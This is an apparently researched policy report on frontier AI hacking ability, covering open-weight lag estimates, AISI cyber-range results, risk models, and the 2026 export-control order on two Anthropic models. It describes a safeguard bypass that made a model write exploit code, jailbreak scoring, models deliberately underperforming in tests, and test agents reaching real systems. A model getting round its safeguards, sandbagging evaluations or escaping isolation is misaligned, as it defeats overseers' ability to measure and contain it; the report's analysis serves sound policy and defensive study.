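OpenAI caught up in late April by releasing GPT-5.5, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts both releases among the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has seen. Glasswing's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was somewhat longer.

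The delay in attackers' access continues after a rival releases a hosted model, if that model has working safeguards. It ends when an equally capable open-weight model is released, so the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is the better measure of how long it lasts.

In July AISI put that lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models from February. On longer simulated attacks it matched a closed model from November 2025. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to a February model's. On 16 October the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months, based on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. In May, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* had put the gap in general ability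 at only four months, so open models may be further behind in hacking.

A lag of six to seven months from 7 April would put an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview between early October and early November 2026. AISI's range starts earlier, in August, and both ranges end by December. Both estimates extrapolate from average lags, and AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

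A developer can lengthen the lag a little by delaying release. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the files of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. But once an open model is released, its lower price helps attackers. A long simulated attack cost AISI roughly $85 with either of two older Claude models, against an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, which didn't get as far.

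Restriction gained the full six or seven months only if Anthropic would otherwise have released Mythos Preview in April without any safeguards, giving attackers access at once. If the realistic alternative was an April release with a filter like the one on Fable 5, restriction only protected against the requests that such a filter would have missed, for the nine weeks until June. Nobody has measured how many intrusions restriction prevented compared with either alternative. Anthropic and OpenAI have published counts of members, credits and flaws found, but these don't measure the effect on attackers.

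### What defenders must do in that time

For the delay to prevent an intrusion at the hypothetical hospital, someone has to find the flaw in its portal, confirm it, report it to the maker, write a fix and send it out. Then the hospital has to install the fix. A strong model speeds up finding the flaw more than any of the later steps. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved to confirming, disclosing and fixing the flaws its model could find, although many members also used the model to write fixes.

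Suppose the lag is 195 days. The portal's maker is a member, finds the flaw on day 20 and confirms it by day 40. The maker then takes 70 days to write, test and release the fix, and the hospital waits another 60 days for a quiet weekend to install it. The hospital installs the fix on day 170, 25 days before the lag ends. If the maker needs 100 days for the fix, the hospital doesn't install it until day 200, and an attacker with an open-weight model could find the flaw first.

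Even this schedule allows too much time, because a published fix can reveal where the flaw is. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. The hospital's 60-day wait would therefore be the most dangerous part of the schedule. According to CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP warned in a joint report that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm many organisations in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than the organisations could fix them.

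The fixes that defenders install during the delay matter more than the delay itself, because they keep protecting the hospital after attackers switch to other tools. The formula in the first section can illustrate this, again with invented figures. When attackers rely heavily on hosted models and 10% of those blocked switch to other tools, access limits cut intrusions from 50 to about 30. Once a good open-weight model exists, the share that switches might rise to 90%, and intrusions would climb back to about 48. But if fixes made in the meantime had lowered an attempt's chance of success from 5% to 3%, there would be about 29 intrusions even with that much switching.

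### Objections and replies

The hospital was not among the first 50 members of Glasswing and was unlikely to be among the next 150. Supporters of a small scheme can argue that it doesn't need to be. Anthropic chose many members because other organisations depend on their code, so one software maker with access can protect thousands of hospitals. But this works only for software whose maker is a member, and it doesn't help with old, unsupported systems or equipment that a hospital has set up badly.

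The companies have since made access easier to get. A hospital, or an independent researcher with a paid plan, can now apply for Anthropic's lowest tier and expect an answer in about two days. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for free use by open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In September OpenAI announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, promising $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services. Training and support may be worth more to the hospital than access, because a better model would not have made it any easier to take the portal offline for a night.

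Security companies complain instead that a competitor with early access can find flaws and build products that they can't match. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. OpenAI presented its scheme as the fairer one, saying it did not think it practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promising objective criteria. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, April 2026) contrasted OpenAI's wider access with Anthropic's list of about 40 organisations.

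Even when a company widens access, it still decides who gets it. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity, a judgement that probably favours well-known firms. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for rejecting an organisation, including the legal environment where it operates and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Both have sensible security justifications, but a power company abroad may find that its access to the top tier depends on a review involving the US government, with no obvious way to make its case to that government.

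Safeguards also block legitimate security work. In August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's previous security model completed only 57.3% of the sensitive requests in the company's test, even though its users had been vetted. The companies' main response is tiered access, and the rise to 95.0% with OpenAI's new model suggests that this can work for the specialists who are admitted. Anthropic tells approved members that some of their legitimate requests may still be blocked.

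Tiered access works badly for victims who have not applied in advance. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller, an architect at the security firm Illumio, said that responders at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had been unable to use frontier models while handling a break-in at the company. He thought Daybreak Blue would close that gap, but it would do so only for responders who had already joined. Some criminals start copying data within hours, so even a two-day review is slow, and hospitals and the firms that help them respond should enrol before an attack.

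The broadest objection is that restriction is pointless because the ability will spread anyway. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that access controls stop working once similar models are widely available, since people can leak, copy or rebuild a gated model and nobody can update the safeguards on a downloaded copy. Risky Business made a similar case in June, based on the progress of open models, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The safeguards on those models are often weak. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

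This objection is right about any particular model once its lag has passed, but it is weaker before then, and each new closed model starts another lag. Zhuo and colleagues also oppose unrestricted release. They would confine AI agents trained for hacking to audited simulated networks and use what the agents learn to train purely defensive ones. They disagree with Anthropic and OpenAI mostly about whether defenders should rely on restriction, and the companies concede much of the point when they describe a narrowing window.

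### What a law could add

Both companies can change their terms at any time. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An applicant it rejects may apply again after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the second application. A law could instead require providers to publish their criteria, give reasons for a refusal and let an independent body hear appeals. Such a law would mainly make the schemes fairer. It would reduce intrusions only where it let in capable defenders whom a company had wrongly rejected, and each appeal would need someone able to judge whether the applicant was dangerous.

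An outside audit would be more directly relevant to security. Auditors could check whether the identity documents and accreditations in a sample of approvals were real, compare refusals across countries and company sizes, and see how quickly the provider acted when its systems flagged a member. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could do the audits if it did not depend on the providers for funding. It would have to protect members' records, which may describe unfixed flaws.

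A legal duty to verify customers would change little for Anthropic or OpenAI, which already verify customers for their most permissive models. It would affect providers that sell similar capabilities without checking who the buyer is, and it would give authorities grounds to act against resellers who hide their customers. The duty could apply only when a provider relaxes its safeguards or sells a model trained for hacking, so that the hospital's nurses would not have to prove their identity to use a chatbot. Like a ban, it would hinder petty criminals more than states and would not affect open-weight models.

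To check that a restriction is justified, a law could also require members to report each year how many of the flaws they found had a fix and how long users took to install it. The regulator could review each restriction every six months to see whether a freely available model could now do the same thing. If so, attackers could use that model, and the restriction would hold back only the defenders who obey it.

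## Testing models for hacking ability before release

A provider or government needs to know how well a model can hack before deciding whether to restrict it. The UK's AISI has tested models for this since 2023, some of them before release, and publishes many of its results.

### From puzzles to simulated networks

AISI started by questioning models in a chat window, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a small system to reach a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

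AISI also tracks the length of task that the best models can finish, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, could not give a reliable figure for how far ahead they were, because the two models solved nearly all of the longest tasks. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more.

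A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time, while an intruder has to complete dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. It gives an agent a starting point, a goal and a limited number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), then counts how many steps the agent completes. AISI repeats the exercise, often ten times, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

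AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from surveying the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range covers roughly what happens after the criminals get through the hypothetical hospital's portal. A second range, Cooling Tower, adds systems that control industrial equipment.

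### From 3 in 10 to 12 in 12

| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
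| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 that finished |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Weeks later, AISI published similar results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) gives AISI's scores on expert-level tasks as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. AISI's first post had given Mythos Preview 73%, so its two reported scores differ by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 2.8-point gap between the two models.

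Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. The April results still show that both models could sometimes take over a weakly defended network, and that a second developer had reached this level within weeks of the first.

A newer version of Mythos Preview, tested in May under the same name, did better. Epoch AI found that Anthropic had given this version to Project Glasswing's partners on 7 April. AISI's first published result therefore understated the hacking ability of the model those partners already had. A testing rule would need to require testing of the version users will get, and a new test when the developer changes it.

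AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range, with the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with a network in three separate parts and many of the protections that security experts recommend. The NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike each of AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route for an agent to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents started with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI told them to take administrative control of the research part and gave them no other guidance.

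*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. One run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

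At these prices, the cost of running a model would do little to limit attacks. Even if real networks were so much harder that only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, each success would cost $16,800 at $168 an attempt. That is well below the $75,000 or more that the lone extortionist of 2025 usually demanded from each victim. But OpenAI had turned off the safeguards in the version that AISI tested, and ordinary customers cannot buy that version.

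### Safeguards, defenders and real networks

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. Testing without safeguards measures the hacking ability an attacker would have if the safeguards failed, if someone stole the model or if an open-weight model caught up. The public version is harder to misuse. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% matters because an attacker can keep trying, so OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers high-risk more closely and has the model refuse more of their requests.

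The lack of active defenders is harder to adjust for. The April ranges had none, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to the alarms. On a real network, security staff who notice an intruder can disconnect the machine it is using and close the accounts it has taken over.

If defenders had a 10% chance (an invented figure) of catching the intruder in each hour, an agent that needed 15.4 hours would finish undetected about 20% of the time, and one that needed 42.6 hours about 1% of the time. A run of 5 hours and 18 minutes would have a 57% chance of finishing undetected. The faster model would therefore be far more dangerous on a monitored network, even though both models succeeded in every finished run on Zero Energy. The real chance of detection depends on how much noise the agent makes,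 and the agents had little reason to limit their noise in those runs.

Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for hacking ability, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its attacks on Zero Energy succeeded every time, while the older model's always failed. GPT-6 Astra was barely better at avoiding detection, the ability that matters most against active defenders. It scored 52% on tasks that required this, compared with 51% for the older model. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not manage to attack fully hardened targets.

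Several other conditions made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. A setup error let the agents reach protected internal services without breaking into the outer machines. AISI had to turn off one Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked fixes issued since September 2026. The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations rely on cloud services to manage accounts and security.

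Real networks have weaknesses that the range lacked, such as forgotten old systems and employees who can be tricked. The hypothetical hospital may also have nobody watching its network at night, in which case a range without defenders is more realistic. The range's lack of defenders is more reassuring for a large bank with a security team on duty around the clock.

AISI's results could also understate the danger to both. AISI said that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could all improve its performance. It also did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker.

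### Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's ability, because GPT-5.5 matched it on several benchmarks and OpenAI had released that model without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examined the public evidence and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate abilities.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several of the older benchmarks, so those tests could not show which was better.

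The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so the increase may have come from more searching rather than a better model. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

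If the largest gain was in exploiting flaws, the greatest added danger is to organisations that have not fixed known flaws. Epoch AI expected wide access to such models to force defenders to install fixes much faster. A benchmark that measured only how well models find flaws could have missed this gain, so governments need to test finding and exploiting separately.

### What the law requires

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave US agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The order also told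 the agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

Those 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. If the partners then have the model to themselves for two months, the government sees it about three months before the public does. A draft of the order had allowed 90 days for government review, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Trump withdrew that draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it would slow American companies competing with China.

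Thirty days is long enough for a test like AISI's of GPT-6.2 Astra, which ran from 10 to 13 November. It is much too short for everyone affected to fix the flaws that a model finds, and would not have been long enough to build the Zero Energy range. The window is therefore useful only to a government that already has a suitable range when the model arrives.

The order also states that its testing section does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Another article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress.

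*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the agencies met their 1 August deadline, but that the White House refused to disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Whether developers can share them matters to Britain, because AISI's results in 2026 came mostly from American models.

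Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on a published benchmark, and the details of a test might help attackers. But the government could publish the framework's procedures without the test questions. Until it does, outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to competing companies.

Developers may have less choice than the order's text suggests. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. Later that month, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be available only to a small set of American companies at the government's request, and called the system involuntary licensing in all but name. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created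 a De Facto Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion. A developer that expects the government to block its model has a strong reason to volunteer for testing. Informal pressure can get a government access quickly, but it gives companies no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them and reduce the risks. These duties have applied since August 2025. Riegler and colleagues explain that the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since August 2026. The office can request information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict its availability. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation.

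These powers are broader on paper than anything in the American order, but a developer can still release a model in Europe without waiting for the AI Office to test it. A restriction may therefore come only after attackers have started using the model. The office also needs testers and cyber ranges good enough to distinguish a dangerous model from a merely capable one. The Act leaves much of that judgement open. For example, its separate duties for high-risk systems require robustness against manipulation without defining it in operational terms. The EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 and August 2028.

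AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. The British government has been considering making testing a legal requirement. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that planned legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. AISI's published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models later. A law that let AISI demand access could allow fairer comparisons, because AISI could run every leading model on the same range before release.

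AISI would still depend on developers' help. It needs a version of each model with the safeguards off, and it may need advice on getting the best performance from that version. A company that resents the test could provide a poorly configured model without breaking the law. The law would therefore need to specify the version, the state of its safeguards, the minimum computing budget and the deadline for giving AISI the model.

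### Who gets the result, and what they can do

The developer can do the most in response to a test result because it controls the release date and the safeguards. OpenAI's written policy rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

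AISI said that its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models met the Critical threshold. Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra could not attack fully hardened targets seems to conflict with that view. Whether it does depends largely on what counts as hardened, since Zero Energy had strong protections but no active defenders. OpenAI did not settle the question before announcing, while Astra was still in development, that it could not rule out Critical ability. It then strengthened the model's safeguards, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra with the Critical rating about two weeks before AISI published its results.

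If a test shows that a model is good at hacking, the government can ask the developer to delay the model or limit who gets it, but whether it can require this depends on the law. Executive Order 14409 lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not require them to warn the operators of hospitals or power stations. Officials could also use a result in secret to protect government networks, which would reduce intrusions there but leave everyone else exposed.

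British organisations learned of the Zero Energy result on 1 December, when AISI published it and the NCSC told them to respond, about two weeks after the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra became available. The safeguards gave defenders some protection in the meantime, but a warning on the day of the test would have given them more time to install fixes. A testing law could require the government to send critical infrastructure operators a short private warning before a model's release, without the details that would help an attacker.

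### Turning scores into expected harm

Deciding whether a delay is justified requires an estimate of how much damage the model would do. In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published nine risk models meant to estimate this damage for different kinds of cyberattack. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success does. Human experts and language models simulating experts estimate these factors for AI models with different benchmark scores. A computer then draws many random combinations from the estimates to produce a range of possible losses.

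The basic calculation is simple. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each attack 20 hospitals a year, that 5% of the attacks succeed and that each success costs the victim $500,000:

expected yearly loss = 100 × 20 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $50 million

A new model then scores so well that the experts expect a group using it to attack three times as often and succeed 6% of the time. The expected annual loss rises to $180 million if every group uses the model, or to $76 million if only 20 do. The same score can therefore imply an extra $130 million or $26 million a year, depending on how many groups use the model. Delaying release by three months would avoid roughly $32.5 million or $6.5 million, which a regulator could compare with the benefit to defenders of having the model sooner.

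The result is only as accurate as the experts' guesses, most of which have not yet been checked against real cases. The benchmarks can also become too easy. SaferAI used Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, but Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview had essentially reached the maximum score. A risk model based on Cybench alone would give about the same estimate for Mythos Preview and a much more capable successor.

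A useful estimate must also count only the harm that a model adds to what attackers can already do. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed a draft scale that applies this idea to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Riegler and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0 to 4, based on how much ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely that ability applies, and how easy the jailbreak is to find and use. A jailbreak scores zero if a publicly available tool could produce the same result in a reasonable time. Applied to whole models, the same rule would lower a hosted model's expected harm once an equally capable open-weight model was released, even if the hosted model's test scores stayed the same.

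### Does the ability belong to the model?

Riegler and colleagues argue that testing a model alone measures the wrong thing, because hacking ability is a property of the model combined with its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In their experiment, a very small open-weight model found all the flaws planted in a test program with a purpose-built harness, but almost none without it. They also cite research in which the same model's success rate on one set of computer tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness.

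If this argument is right, a developer's test shows only the minimum its model can do. Someone with a better harness, more computing power or a better understanding of the model's strengths may get more out of it. Some models have also deliberately underperformed in tests. The 2025 espionage campaign fits the argument, since the framework took the most human effort.

Riegler and colleagues would make whoever combines a model with a harness responsible for assessing the combination. They know criminals would ignore this duty and intend it for companies, testers and buyers who rely on capability figures. They also want developers to publish their test conditions and to test open-weight models especially thoroughly before release, because nobody can control those models afterwards. European law does not clearly cover the person who builds a harness. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who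 modifies a model becomes its legal provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into training the original, and building a harness uses none.

Restricting the best models could stop most attackers, because they lack the skill to build a good harness. Riegler and colleagues accept this for the typical attacker, but reply that states and organised criminals have the skill, and that anyone can use a harness once its maker publishes it. Makers had already published attack frameworks by September 2026.

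They acknowledge that they used only one small model on one test program, so they cannot tell whether a larger model would have needed the harness. AISI's December results suggest that a larger model might need less of one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, while both Astra models succeeded, partly by building the tools they lacked. As models get better at building their own tools, testing them without a harness will show more of what an attacker could do with them.

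Riegler and colleagues also support keeping limits on models. If a developer cannot know how much ability others will get from its model, holding the model back is a sensible precaution. But they disagree with policies that rely on limits alone. A government following their advice would test each important model with several harnesses, including the best public attack framework, and test it again when a much better framework appeared.

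### Intrusions that testing cannot reach

Testing before release works best for hosted models whose developers cooperate. The US framework excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the consultancy Monument Advocacy, told Axios the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two families of open models from China. The EU's duties apply to the most capable open-weight models on the European market, but a ban cannot remove copies already downloaded. AISI and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 anyway, and defenders could at least use the results to estimate how much time they had.

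Resellers and stolen keys also let criminals avoid some of the safeguards a provider might add after a bad test result. A criminal using somebody else's account would pass an identity check, but if the provider trained the model to refuse more requests, those refusals would still apply to them.

A test can show that a model is good at finding flaws, but not which flaws attackers will use the model to find. The maker of the hospital's portal would still need to find and fix the particular flaw that threatens the hospital. Executive Order 14409 leaves that work to a separate vulnerability clearinghouse.

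Testing can itself cause an intrusion. The tester gives an agent hacking tools, often turns off its safeguards and tells it to break into something, so a mistake in the setup can give it access to real networks. In the summer of 2026, models from four companies got onto real systems in this way. A law that requires more tests without requiring strict isolation would make such accidents more likely.

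## The export-control order that withdrew two models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, both released three days earlier. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government had never before used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

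On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Glasswing still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic negotiated their access with the government.

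### The bypass behind the order

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

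Anthropic later tested this. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside experts made a similar point. According to Cybersecurity Dive, security executives and researchers wrote in an open letter that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter had 76 signatures by 15 June.

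Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter to the company. He feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor reported that officials also worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company.

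That worry makes more sense for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. A foreign service that gained access through a partner would have had a very capable model with few safeguards. A member of the public who used Amazon's bypass on Fable 5 got help that several other models would also have given. The government could have restricted Mythos 5 abroad without taking Fable 5 from the public, but it put both models under the same order.

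### What Anthropic did to get the models back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, CAISI thought highly of safeguards that the order treated as inadequate.

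Lutnick attached conditions when he lifted the order. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to work with it on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to show them its reports on misuse before publication. These commitments partly fill the legal gap that the 2025 espionage campaign exposed, but only for Anthropic. Reporting to the government also doesn't guarantee that a hospital with an intruder in its network will be warned.

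### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request rather than an order. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and had expected to release it in stages. On 26 June it released the model to only about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the limited release a short-term step and objected to making such limits the default because they keep the best tools from defenders and other users.

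CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cited a source who said the government had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that companies decide when to release their models and need no permission.

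About a week later, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), described the choice differently. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary pathway in Executive Order 14409. OpenAI had therefore seen what could happen to a company that resisted.

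But the request did less damage than the order. It made users wait 13 days for GPT-5.6, which they had never had, while the order took away Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after users had started to rely on them.

### Is remote use an export?

Export controls mostly govern things that leave the country, such as chips, machines and technical drawings. They also cover "deemed exports". If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Russian colleague in the same office, the law can treat that as an export to Russia.

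BIS can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company, without consulting the public, by sending it a private "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered every foreign national.

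According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions. One authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second provision could more easily justify a ban on a Chinese intelligence agency than on a Canadian hospital.

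It is harder to say what Anthropic exports when someone in Canada types a question into Fable 5. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, are the clearest example of controlled technology. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that some of those employees may be needed to fix the safeguards.

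An answer from Fable 5 might be an export in some cases. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could include code for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify particular answers or the controlled items those answers would help someone build.

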